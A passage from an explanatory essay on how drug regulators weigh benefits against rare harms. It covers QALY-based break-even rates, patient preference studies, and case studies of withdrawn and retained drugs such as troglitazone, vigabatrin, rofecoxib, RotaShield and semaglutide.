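Suppose a patient who has a fatal reaction loses 30 QALYs. The table gives the break-even rate for three sizes of benefit. The last column uses the rule of three from the previous section to show how many patients would have to take the drug without a fatal reaction before the upper confidence bound fell to the break-even rate. In general, that number is 3*h*/*b*.

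| Average benefit | Equivalent in full health | Break-even rate | Patients needed with no fatal reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 QALYs | about 110 days | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 0.01 QALYs | under 4 days | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.003 QALYs | about 1 day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Many medicines probably give their average user between one day and a few months of full health, so fatal reactions at rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 can determine whether such a drug is worth taking.

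The table also shows the limits of trials of the usual size. If no patients die in a trial of 3,000, the upper bound on the death rate equals the break-even rate for a drug with a benefit of 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days of full health. If the benefit is smaller, the trial cannot rule out a death rate that would make the drug harmful on balance.

Most serious reactions are not fatal, and the break-even rate rises as the loss from a reaction gets smaller. If the reaction is a short hospital stay, with a loss of 0.05 QALYs, and the drug's benefit is 0.003 QALYs, the break-even rate is 6 in 100, which is 600 times the rate for a death.

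When a drug causes several kinds of harm, we have to add them up. Imagine a drug with a benefit of 0.01 QALYs per patient and the following harms:

| Harm | Rate | Loss per case | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 10,000 | 30 QALYs | 0.003 QALYs |
| Lasting disability | 1 in 2,000 | 10 QALYs | 0.005 QALYs |
| Short hospital stay | 1 in 100 | 0.05 QALYs | 0.0005 QALYs |

The total loss is 0.0085 QALYs, so the drug is slightly better than no treatment. If the death rate were 1 in 5,000, the total loss would be 0.0115 QALYs and the drug would do more harm than good. Each harm is below its break-even rate in both cases, so a regulator who checked the harms one at a time would miss the net harm in the second case.

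### When another treatment exists

The calculation so far compares a drug with no treatment. If patients already have another option, what matters is how much the new drug adds. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the benefits of the old and new drugs, and *r*₁ for the old drug's rate of the same harm, the break-even rate for the new drug becomes

*r*₁ + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*h*

For the migraine drug, suppose a day with migraine is worth 0.4 days of full health less than a day without. Preventing 24 migraine days a year then gains 9.6 days of full health, or 0.026 QALYs. If each death loses 30 QALYs, the break-even rate is about 1 in 1,100. The actual rate of 1 in 3,000 is well below this, so the drug is much better than no treatment.

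The established drug prevents 18 days of migraine and has no known fatal reactions. The new drug prevents only 6 more, a gain worth less than 0.007 QALYs, so its break-even rate falls to about 1 in 4,600. At 1 in 3,000, it is now worse than the established drug. If the established drug itself killed 1 patient in 5,000, the new drug's break-even rate would be about 1 in 2,400, and it would again be the better choice.

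This doesn't settle whether the FDA should refuse the drug. For patients whom the established drug doesn't help, the new drug should still be compared with no treatment, and a regulator could approve it for them alone. Blood tests might also change the answer. If they prevented just over a third of the deaths, the death rate would fall below 1 in 4,600 and the new drug would be slightly better than the old one, ignoring the burden of the tests.

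### How much risk patients accept

So far the weights have come from an analyst, but researchers can also estimate them from patients' choices. In a discrete choice experiment, they show participants pairs of imaginary treatments and ask which treatment in each pair they would take. The treatments differ in a few features, such as how well they relieve symptoms and how often they cause a fatal reaction. Researchers vary these features between pairs so that participants repeatedly have to trade relief against risk.

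A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the answers. In a common version, each treatment has a score *V*, which rises with its benefits and falls with its risks, and the probability that someone prefers treatment A to treatment B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. The maximum acceptable risk is the increase in risk that exactly cancels the benefit.

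For example, the model might estimate that going from severe to mild symptoms adds 1.2 to a treatment's score, and that each percentage point of yearly fatal risk subtracts 1.5. The maximum acceptable risk is then 1.2/1.5 = 0.8%, or 1 in 125 per year. At half that risk, the treatment scores 0.6 higher than staying with severe symptoms, and the model predicts that 65% of patients would choose it. The ratio has the same form as *b*/*h*, but the weights come from the people who would take the drug.

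The health economist F. Reed Johnson and colleagues used this method with people who have Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. On average, the patients were willing to accept small yearly risks of fatal complications if their symptoms improved enough.

The FDA considers patient preference studies most useful when a treatment has significant risks relative to its benefits, when patients' views vary a lot, or when patients are likely to value the benefits differently from doctors. It asks researchers to use a broad, representative sample and to set the analysis plan in advance. Even a well-run preference study cannot make up for missing evidence that a drug works.

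I would expect these experiments to be better at showing that patients care about a benefit than at fixing a precise limit on risk.

People find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, and their choices between imaginary treatments have no consequences. If the survey offered only risks between 0.5% and 5%, a figure for much rarer harms also depends on the assumption that the weights stay the same outside that range.

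An average can also mislead. If half of the patients would accept a yearly risk of 1.5% and the other half only 0.1%, the average is 0.8%, which fits neither group. CIOMS discusses latent class analysis, a technique for finding such groups in the answers.

### Value judgements on a single scale

Critics can fairly object that the break-even calculation makes a moral choice look technical. Valuing a death at 30 QALYs implies that the death of someone with 5 healthy years left counts for a sixth as much. With a benefit of 0.01 QALYs, the break-even rate for such patients would be 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 3,000. A regulator who followed this calculation would accept six times as many deaths among older patients, which many people would find unfair.

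The choice of weights can also decide the result when everyone agrees on the facts. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a medical panel's suggestion that some healthy women take tamoxifen or raloxifene to prevent breast cancer. Among 1,000 women over five years, the drugs prevent seven to nine invasive breast cancers but cause four to seven cases of blood clots and about four uterine cancers. The harms slightly outnumber the benefits if every event counts equally, but the benefits are clearly larger if a breast cancer counts twice as much as each of the other events.

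The main reply is that regulators have to weigh these outcomes, whether or not they write the weights down. If a regulator approves a drug with a benefit of 0.01 QALYs per patient and a death rate of 1 in 1,000, and believes the drug does more good than harm, it has valued a death at no more than 10 QALYs. If the weights are written down, others can at least see the assumption and test whether a different one would change the decision.

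Enough pain relief could justify a death, though some people may doubt this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a drug that dramatically reduces arthritis pain but causes a fatal heart attack in 1 in 100,000 users. If each death loses 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), that risk shortens the average user's expected healthy life by less than three hours. Most people with severe arthritis would surely accept this, since people take comparable risks for much smaller benefits whenever they drive for pleasure.

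These replies are a convincing case for doing the calculation, but they do not show that QALYs are the right scale. For example, the method would work just as well if a regulator gave every death the same weight regardless of age.

### Who bears the harm

A favourable average can also hide a very unequal outcome. Suppose 10,000 people take a drug with a benefit of 0.01 QALYs each, and 2 of them die. The group gains 100 QALYs and loses 60 from the deaths, but two people have died so that the others could each gain less than four days of full health.

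One can answer that nobody knew beforehand who would die. Each user faced the same small risk and the same likely benefit, and could reasonably have chosen to take the drug. This is a good answer if users know about the risk and share it equally. It fails if both deaths were among the 100 users with a particular gene. Their risk was 1 in 50, with an average loss of 0.6 QALYs, and they should not have taken the drug. It also fails when the drug harms somebody who never agreed to the risk. For this reason, when the FDA assesses controlled drugs such as opioids, it considers the risks that misuse and accidental exposure pose to people other than the patient.

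Benefits can be just as uneven. Suppose a tenth of patients gain 0.3 QALYs from a drug and the rest gain nothing, while 1 in 500 users dies. The average benefit is 0.03 QALYs and the average loss is 0.06, so the drug is harmful overall, but it is clearly worth taking for the tenth who benefit. If doctors can identify these patients in advance, the regulator can approve the drug for them. If doctors can't, the FDA says it would refuse the drug, even if some patients wanted it and would have benefited.

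Separate totals for benefit and harm can also hide whether the same people experience both. Suppose that in each of two trials, 60 of 100 patients improve and 20 have a serious reaction. In the first trial, all 20 reactions are among patients who improved, while in the second they are all among patients who did not. In the second case, doctors might prevent many of the reactions by stopping the drug as soon as it fails to work. CIOMS recommends looking at benefits and risks patient by patient, and describes a method that ranks each patient's outcome as a whole, from survival without a serious event down to death.

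### Deaths from drugs and deaths from delay

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA puts too much emphasis on the deaths that drugs cause, because those deaths are easier to identify than deaths caused by delaying a drug. When an approved drug kills people, their families and doctors may learn the cause, and newspapers may blame the agency. Hardly anyone can name the people whom a delayed drug would have saved.

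Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the idea with a weight *w* on deaths from the drug. If a drug's benefits raise the probability of survival by *i* and its harms lower it by *r*, a decision maker with weight *w* accepts the drug when *i* is greater than *w* × *r*. With *w* = 1.5, a treatment that kills 10% of patients has to save more than 15%. The same weight would lower a break-even rate of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,500. They themselves favour a weight of 1, which maximizes the chance of survival.

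Viscusi and Zeckhauser also warn against setting separate standards for safety and efficacy. A regulator might require a drug to save at least 2% of patients and kill no more than 1%. It would then approve a drug that saves 2.1% and kills 0.9%, a net gain of 12 lives per 1,000 patients, but reject one that saves 10% and kills 4%, a net gain of 60. Viscusi and Zeckhauser present this as a simplified picture of the FDA, and they concede that outsiders cannot readily see how the agency weighs benefits against risks. The FDA's 2023 guidance, in which the acceptable risk rises with the benefit, does not fit the picture well.

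The evidence on delay is mixed too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median time to approval for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and that by 2012 other researchers no longer found that the United States clearly lagged behind other countries. They also cite findings that drugs with longer reviews had fewer adverse reactions, so faster approval may have made drugs less safe.

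Whether delaying a drug's approval saves lives depends on how likely the delay is to uncover a serious problem. Imagine a drug for a million patients that prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 100. Delaying it by a year results in 900 more deaths. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the drug really causes 2,000 deaths a year, that another year of testing would reveal this, and that doctors would otherwise take five years to notice. The delay then prevents an expected 500 deaths but results in an expected 810, so immediate approval is better. If the chance of the hidden problem is 20%, the delay prevents an expected 1,000 deaths and results in 720, so waiting is better.

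Regulators also have reason to doubt estimates of benefit. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recount how doctors told Zeckhauser and his wife Sally, who had advanced breast cancer, that a bone marrow transplant had a 4% treatment mortality. The doctors were reluctant to recommend such procedures, but when pressed they guessed that a transplant would improve her chance of survival by 10%. The couple went ahead, which was sensible on those figures, and she recovered. But later randomized trials of such transplants in breast cancer found little or no improvement in overall survival, so the 10% may well have been too high. If the true gain for patients like her was below 4%, the doctors were right to be reluctant, even though they cited only the deaths as their reason.

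Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty about a drug can be a reason to try it. They compare a treatment known to work half the time with a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Both have a 50% chance of success at first, but a patient who starts with the new treatment can keep it if it works and switch if it fails. Over two periods, this strategy averages about 1.08 successes, compared with 1 for the known treatment. By the same reasoning, a regulator that can withdraw a drug later should be more willing to approve an uncertain one now.

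The argument depends on learning quickly from the results. In the example, the patient knows after one period whether the treatment has worked. But no patient or doctor can see a small rise in the rate of heart attacks, and most trials are too small to detect one. Millions of people could take the drug for years before anyone knew to switch.

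## Drugs withdrawn and drugs kept at similar rates

The diabetes drug troglitazone and the epilepsy drug felbamate both went on sale in the US in the 1990s. Doctors soon found that troglitazone could cause liver failure and that felbamate could cause aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Both conditions can be fatal, and their estimated rates were similar, at around one patient in several thousand. Troglitazone left the US market in 2000, but felbamate remained available to people with severe epilepsy.

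The table compares these two drugs with six other products. Some of the rates are per patient and others per year of treatment, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Product and use | Benefit | Alternatives at the time | Estimated rate of harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troglitazone, type 2 diabetes | Lower blood sugar | Two similar drugs by 2000 | Severe liver injury in 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000 patients | Left the UK market in 1997 and the US market in 2000 |
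| Bromfenac, pain | Short-term relief | Many similar painkillers | Liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 patients | Left the US market in 1998 |
| Felbamate, severe epilepsy | Fewer seizures | Few for patients whom other drugs had failed | Aplastic anaemia in perhaps 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 patients a year | Stayed on the US market with strong warnings |
| Vigabatrin, severe epilepsy | Fewer seizures | Few for patients whom other drugs had failed | Loss of part of the visual field in 44% of patients, against 7% of controls | FDA approval in 2009 with a safety programme |
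| Rofecoxib, pain and arthritis | Relief with fewer stomach ulcers | Many other painkillers | 1 extra heart attack, stroke or similar event per 140 patients a year | Left the market worldwide in 2004 |
| RotaShield, rotavirus vaccine | Protection from severe diarrhoea | No other rotavirus vaccine | 1 or 2 extra bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants | Left the US market in 1999 |
| Later rotavirus vaccines | Protection from severe diarrhoea | Each other | 1 extra bowel obstruction per 20,000 to 100,000 infants | Stayed in routine use |
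| Semaglutide, diabetes and obesity | Weight loss, lower blood sugar, fewer heart attacks and strokes | Related drugs, perhaps with the same risk | About 1 extra optic-nerve injury per 10,000 patients a year | Stayed on the market with new warnings |

### Liver failure, aplastic anaemia and the next best drug

None of the 2,510 patients who took troglitazone before its approval in January 1997 had liver failure, but two had jaundice with extremely high liver enzymes. In a later trial, one of 585 people on the drug died of liver failure despite a transplant. The FDA estimates from these data that the rate of severe liver injury is about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000.

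Doctors received four letters between 1997 and 1999 urging careful use and monthly blood tests, but the letters hardly changed their practice. Even perfect compliance would have given only partial protection, because in 19 of 94 reported cases of liver failure, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month.

Troglitazone left the US market in March 2000. By then patients could take rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, which worked about as well and showed little or no sign of causing liver damage. Troglitazone was no more dangerous than before, but the rate of serious harm its benefits could justify had fallen close to zero, because it no longer offered most patients any extra benefit. Rosiglitazone was later suspected of causing heart attacks, so troglitazone had been compared with a replacement whose risks were not fully known.

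The FDA saw warning signs in bromfenac's trials and approved the drug in July 1997 for no more than ten days' use. Doctors prescribed it for longer to people with arthritis, and reports of liver failure arrived within six months. Every severe case followed more than ten days of treatment. The reports continued despite stronger warnings, and the drug left the market in June 1998 because patients had plenty of other painkillers. The estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 reflects how doctors prescribed bromfenac in practice, and the rate might have been acceptable if they had followed the label.

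The case for keeping felbamate on the market was stronger. According to its US labeling, aplastic anaemia may be more than 100 times as common among users as in the general population, where it affects 2 to 5 people per million a year. A hundredfold increase would mean 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 users a year. The labeling also estimates that 20% to 30% of people with aplastic anaemia die of it, so a user's yearly risk of dying this way would be between about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 7,000. Felbamate can also cause fatal liver failure. The labeling recommends it only for people who have not done well on other drugs and whose epilepsy is severe enough to justify these risks. Uncontrolled seizures can also be fatal, so going without the drug is dangerous for these patients.

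### Why withdrawn drugs often fall below the range

According to the FDA, most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or transplantation in no more than about 1 in 10,000 users. A drug can therefore be withdrawn for serious harm at a rate below the range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while vigabatrin remains on the market with a rate far above it.

The FDA's figure partly reflects which drugs reach the market. If a drug caused liver failure in 1 in 500 patients, a trial programme of 3,000 people would probably include about six cases, and few companies would continue developing it. Most drugs that regulators later have to remove cause harm too rarely for it to show up in trials. The figure therefore indicates the rate below which trials stop detecting liver failure, and is weak evidence of how much liver failure the agency would tolerate.

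The rate of death or transplant also leaves out less severe liver injuries. Under Hy's Law, about one in ten patients with drug-induced liver injury and raised bilirubin die or need a transplant, so a drug that causes either outcome in 1 in 10,000 patients will cause such injuries in about 1 in 1,000. Many of those patients need hospital care, so the rate of all serious liver reactions may be well within the range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 even when the rate of death or transplant is at its lower end.

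Knowing whether 1 in 10,000 is a dividing line also requires the rates of liver damage for drugs that stayed on the market. The FDA says liver damage limited the use of several drugs without ending it, including felbamate and the tuberculosis drug isoniazid, but doesn't give their rates. Tuberculosis is often fatal without treatment, so a rate of liver damage that would rule out a painkiller is easier to accept for isoniazid.

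### Vigabatrin and the "One Percent Doctrine"

RAPS suggests in its handbook that the FDA has an informal limit for the worst harms. The idea comes from American counterterrorism after 2001, when some officials argued that the government should respond to a 1% chance of a devastating attack as if it were a certainty. RAPS claims that the FDA applies "something similar" to devastating reactions such as death or loss of sight, and so tries to keep the risk far below 1%, with vigabatrin as its example.

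Vigabatrin can permanently narrow a patient's field of vision, from the edges inward. RAPS gives a rate of 30% in adults. *Vigabatrin (Sabril) for the Treatment of Refractory Complex Focal Seizures in Adults* describes a review of 32 observational studies with 1,678 patients, in which 44% of those on the drug had visual field loss, compared with 7% of controls, an excess of more than 1 in 3. Estimates from individual studies range from 17% to 86%, according to *Does the Swedish Interactive Threshold Algorithm (SITA) accurately map visual field loss*. The rate also depends on the testing method, with one common automated test finding the defect two and a half times as often as an older manual one.

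The vision loss ranges from mild to severe tunnel vision, and many patients don't notice the early stages. It is irreversible, but the FDA still approved vigabatrin in 2009. *Pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic properties of the new AEDs* explains that the approval covered only infantile spasms, a severe epilepsy of early childhood, and adults whose seizures had continued despite other drugs. In trials with 756 such adults, patients who added vigabatrin were perhaps two to three times as likely as those on placebo to have their seizures at least halved.

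*Adverse Ocular Effects of Systemic Medications* notes that the approval came with a mandatory safety programme. Doctors should test patients' eyes every three months and stop the drug after three months if it isn't helping. These measures limit how many people lose vision without benefiting from the drug, but they cannot restore lost vision.

If the doctrine means that the FDA keeps devastating harms below 1%, vigabatrin is a clear counterexample, because its rate is above 30%. A 1% limit also does not explain why troglitazone and bromfenac were withdrawn, because their rates were 30 to 100 times lower than 1%.

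RAPS's example fits better if the doctrine is about acting on uncertain dangers. When the FDA approved vigabatrin, nobody had established how often it damaged children's sight, and RAPS says the agency required the programme partly because of the possible harm. The caution was reasonable, and *Infantile spasms (West syndrome)* reports a later study in which 1 in 16 children treated in infancy had lost part of their visual field when tested at age 6 to 12.

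Even so, a 30% rate in adults made harm in children quite likely, so we can infer little from the decision about how the FDA would treat a 1% chance. Also, the 1% in the doctrine is the probability that a danger exists, whereas a drug's rate is the share of users it harms. If there is a 1% chance that a drug blinds every user, the expected number of blind patients is the same as if it is certain to blind 1 in 100. But a small further study would quickly show whether the first drug is dangerous, whereas the second drug's risk is already known.

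### Heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller that caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs of its kind. The APPROVe trial tested whether it could also stop bowel growths from coming back. In 2005 the gastroenterologist Robert Bresalier and colleagues reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a difference of about 1 extra event per 140 patients a year.

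The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the relative risk of 1.19 to 3.11. If we take the placebo rate as exact, this corresponds to an excess of between 1 in 670 and 1 in 60 a year. Even a rate of 1 in 670 is higher than the estimated rate of liver failure with troglitazone.

The maker withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004, about five years after its launch. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) reports that it had been the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada the year before. Heart attacks and strokes are too common for individual doctors to have noticed the extra cases among patients taking the drug.

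The withdrawal of rofecoxib is hard to reconcile with the continued acceptance of diclofenac, an older painkiller. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, cite a 2014 study that found the two drugs had similar cardiovascular risks and recommended revoking diclofenac's licences internationally. Yet almost 90% of the 137 countries they examined had diclofenac on their national lists of essential medicines. Both drugs relieve pain, and rofecoxib was if anything easier on the stomach. If the risks are that close, a difference in benefit does not explain why rofecoxib was withdrawn while most of these countries still listed diclofenac as essential.

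### Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The first vaccine against it in the United States, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 on placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the authorities had 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. The CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

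Regulators accept the least risk when patients are healthy infants, but RotaShield's benefit was also large. Before vaccination, rotavirus sent at least 55,000 American children to hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. Vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born each year would have caused about 400 to 800 extra bowel obstructions, most of them treatable. On these figures, RotaShield would probably have prevented far more serious illness than it caused, and no other rotavirus vaccine was available to replace it.

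The decision is easier to understand if the authorities gave extra weight to harm from the vaccine itself, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser say regulators tend to do. The authorities may also have worried that parents would lose confidence in other vaccines. That concern is legitimate, since a fall in measles vaccination could cause more deaths than RotaShield prevented, but the rate of harm from one vaccine does not measure that risk.

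Companies had to show that two later vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, did not carry the same risk, and they tested each in more than 60,000 infants. In the RotaTeq trial, 6 vaccinated infants and 5 on placebo had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. For Rotarix the numbers were 6 and 7 within 31 days. Monitoring after approval eventually found a small excess of cases, which the CDC puts at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants.

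The highest estimate for the new vaccines is half the lowest estimate for RotaShield. Both vaccines stayed in use, and rotavirus vaccine is now on the World Health Organization's model list of essential medicines.

### Optic-nerve injury with semaglutide

In June 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that semaglutide, the active ingredient of the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, can cause non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION). This is a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can permanently damage sight, usually in one eye at a time. According to EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025), semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, adding about one case per 10,000 person-years. The agency recommended adding NAION to the product information and stopping treatment if it occurs.

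The FDA followed on 9 November 2026 with a warning for all GLP-1 drugs, though its estimates of the excess are lower. Mint's *FDA flags potential vision loss risk linked to GLP-1 drugs* reports that the agency pooled 126 trials with 134,253 participants and found 10 probable cases among people on the drugs and 5 in the comparison groups. The rates were 6.4 and 3.8 per 100,000 person-years, an excess of about 1 in 38,000 a year. If the drugs had no effect, at least 10 of the 15 cases would fall in the larger GLP-1 group by chance about a quarter of the time.

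The trials alone would therefore be weak evidence for a warning. The FDA also examined the records of adults with type 2 diabetes. Users of GLP-1 drugs had 30 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years, against 26 for one older class of diabetes drug and 31 for another. Whether the GLP-1 rate looks higher depends on which older class is the fairer comparison, and the patients may differ because doctors do not choose between these drugs at random. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, told CBS News that the data did not establish cause and effect (*GLP-1 drugs, popular for weight loss, get FDA warning*). But several other studies of medical records also link the drugs to the condition, according to *A Physician Explains GLP-1s’ Biggest Potential Side Effect*, a Nautilus article by a clinician who worked on one of them.

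He puts the number of American users at 30 million. If all of them took the drugs for a year, the FDA's trial estimate would mean about 800 extra cases. The EMA's estimate would mean about 3,000 if it applied to everyone. He still thinks the risk should not deter people who take the drugs for an approved condition on their doctor's advice.

The EMA's estimate of the rate of NAION with semaglutide is close to the estimated rate of liver failure with bromfenac. But liver failure kills or requires a transplant, while NAION usually leaves the patient with sight in the other eye. Many other drugs could relieve the pain that bromfenac treated. Some GLP-1 drugs reduce heart attacks, strokes and deaths in certain patients, and these events are far more common than NAION. Withdrawing bromfenac and keeping semaglutide therefore seems justified.

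### When the evidence is a handful of reports

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviews the world literature on medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. It records the best evidence available before each drug's first withdrawal. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was anecdotal reports. Only 76 products, about one in six, had a cohort study, a randomized trial or a systematic review.

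This looks like a serious problem for rate thresholds. Case reports cannot measure excess risk, so in most of these withdrawals the authorities had no figure for it to compare with a limit.

A few cases can be enough, however, when the illness almost never occurs otherwise. In 1997 the epidemiologist David Kaufman and colleagues confirmed 23 cases of aplastic anaemia among about 110,000 American users of felbamate. At the background rate of 2 to 5 cases per million people a year, fewer than one case would be expected even if every user had taken the drug for a full year. They estimated a rate of 27 to 209 per million users, depending on how many of the cases they attributed to felbamate. The most probable figure was 127 per million, or about 1 in 7,900. Any unreported cases would make the true rate higher.

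Reports like these can show that a drug's rate of harm is probably above a limit such as 1 in 10,000, but they cannot show that it is below that limit, because cases are under-reported. If the illness is common, the reports are of little use for showing either.

The evidence on the products in this section fits that pattern. *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, the table that accompanies the review, classes the evidence as case reports for troglitazone, bromfenac and felbamate, which caused harms that are rare in people not taking a drug. The evidence was a systematic review for rofecoxib, whose harms are common even without a drug, and a non-randomized study for RotaShield. Intussusception occurs in unvaccinated infants too, but the extra cases clustered in the two weeks after the first dose, when few would have occurred by chance.

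Withdrawals have also come to rely less on case reports, which were used for 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last figure covers only 26 products. In *Drug safety*, a commentary on the review, Rawson (2016) objects that 187 of the 462 products, including 23 from before 1900, were launched before 1961, when regulators demanded much less testing. He considers these older products of little relevance to current practice.

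Reports can still lead regulators to remove a drug that is worth keeping. Charles and colleagues argue that if a safety concern is serious, waiting for stronger evidence would be unethical. Their argument is persuasive when that evidence would come from a new randomized trial, which would expose more people to the drug. It is less persuasive when the evidence could come from existing medical records, because regulators could order that study while they restrict the drug.

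### Different decisions in different countries

Onakpoya and colleagues found that 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in only one country. These counts are weak evidence that regulators disagreed because, as Rawson points out, the review did not establish where each product was on sale. A drug that only one country had approved could only be withdrawn there. The review also defined withdrawal broadly. Its list includes aspirin and codeine, and it counts felbamate as withdrawn in the United States, where the FDA only limited its use.

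Regulators have still clearly disagreed about some drugs. Troglitazone left the British market in 1997, more than two years before it left the American one. Canada withdrew tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, in 1998 because of liver damage, while the United States kept it but restricted its use. Norway withdrew vigabatrin in 1991, partly because of animal studies, and the FDA approved it 18 years later. The EMA's 2025 decision on GLP-1 drugs covered only semaglutide, while the FDA's warning covers the whole class.

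Countries sometimes have good reason to disagree about a drug, because it can do more good in one country than in another. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, so the vaccine RotaShield would have been worth using there even at a much higher rate of bowel obstruction than would be acceptable in the United States. Other disagreements look more like neglect. Charles and colleagues found that 39 countries listed the antipsychotic thioridazine as an essential medicine, although it had been withdrawn worldwide in 2005 because it could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

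When two regulators disagree about a drug, outsiders often cannot tell whether they disagree about how dangerous it is or about how much danger its benefits justify. Lexchin found that Canada withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, half of the 22 without any earlier serious safety warning. Health Canada, the national regulator, described its grounds for safety action only vaguely, as a matter of "sound scientific judgement". To identify the source of a disagreement, outsiders would need regulators to publish both the rate of harm they believe a drug causes and the rate they would accept.

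## How an accepted rate is revised after approval

When a regulator approves a drug, it has only a rough idea of how often the drug causes rare harms. That estimate can change once a hundred thousand people have taken the drug, and so can the value of the drug's benefit. Regulators therefore keep reviewing drugs after approval and respond to most new dangers with a warning or a restriction.

### From a signal to a decision

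A review usually starts with a safety signal. In guidance for its safety staff, the FDA (2024) defines a signal as information suggesting that a drug may cause a new harm, or that a known harm has a new aspect, if the link is likely enough to deserve checking. Signals come from doctors' reports, journals, trials, other regulators and sometimes journalists' questions. FDA reviewers generally screen all incoming reports on a new drug every week for three years, and after that only those that mention events of particular interest.

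Reviewers rank signals by how serious the harm is and how many people it could affect. For an important signal, a team from several disciplines decides what counts as a case, sets aside reports that don't fit, and judges whether the drug caused the rest. The drug is a more convincing cause if the illness cleared up when the patient stopped taking it and came back when they resumed. Because reports alone cannot give a reliable rate, the agency also studies medical records and insurance claims where it can, for example through its Sentinel network of databases.

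The team then weighs the drug's benefits and risks again. The FDA can change the labeling, publish a warning, order a new study, restrict who may prescribe or receive the drug, or suspend or withdraw its approval. It restricts a drug through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which may require special training for doctors or regular blood tests for patients. The FDA can impose such conditions only if it would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw the drug. If the evidence that the drug caused the harm is too weak, the agency can keep monitoring the drug.

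*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) describes a similar approach in Spain. If experts find a risk acceptable under the current conditions of use, the agency informs doctors and may recommend monitoring. If they find it acceptable only for some patients or uses, the agency restricts the drug, and if unacceptable, the drug leaves the market. Of 92 alerts from 2013 to 2019, 41 led to changes in the official product information and 8 to a withdrawal.

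No fixed rate triggers any of these steps. In 2007, however, the US Congress told the FDA to summarize the reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. If none of 10,000 users had a particular reaction, and any case would have been reported, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 3,300. But the FDA found that the summaries largely duplicated its existing reviews, and many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. Congress later dropped the requirement.

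### Why the judgement changes

The break-even rate from earlier, *b*/*h*, helps to separate the reasons for a revision. The harm may turn out to be more or less frequent than expected (a change in *r*), or each case may do more or less damage (a change in *h*). What the drug offers may also change, as when troglitazone lost most of its advantage to two safer drugs. The FDA lists the availability of other treatments among the things it reconsiders after approval. Doctors may also learn to prevent the harm, by recognizing which patients not to treat or by catching the reaction early.

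Accepted rates are commonly revised after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one new safety event. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings (the most prominent kind in US labeling), 59 were safety communications and only 3 were withdrawals. Fricker reported for the cancer news site ecancer that half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

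A drug can count toward the 32% even if its benefits still outweigh its risks, because the FDA sometimes issues a safety communication while it is still investigating, and a drug with a boxed warning can be well worth taking. The study also cannot show how many dangers went unnoticed. Its lead author, Nicholas Downing, told Brennan that it could not show whether the "right number" of events were being found, but he thought linking large sets of medical data might uncover them sooner.

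The proportion depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 on early evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But 33 of the drugs had new entries in the warnings section of the labeling, a type of change that the study of 222 products did not count. Only 6 had a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

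### Alosetron: the same rate in different patients

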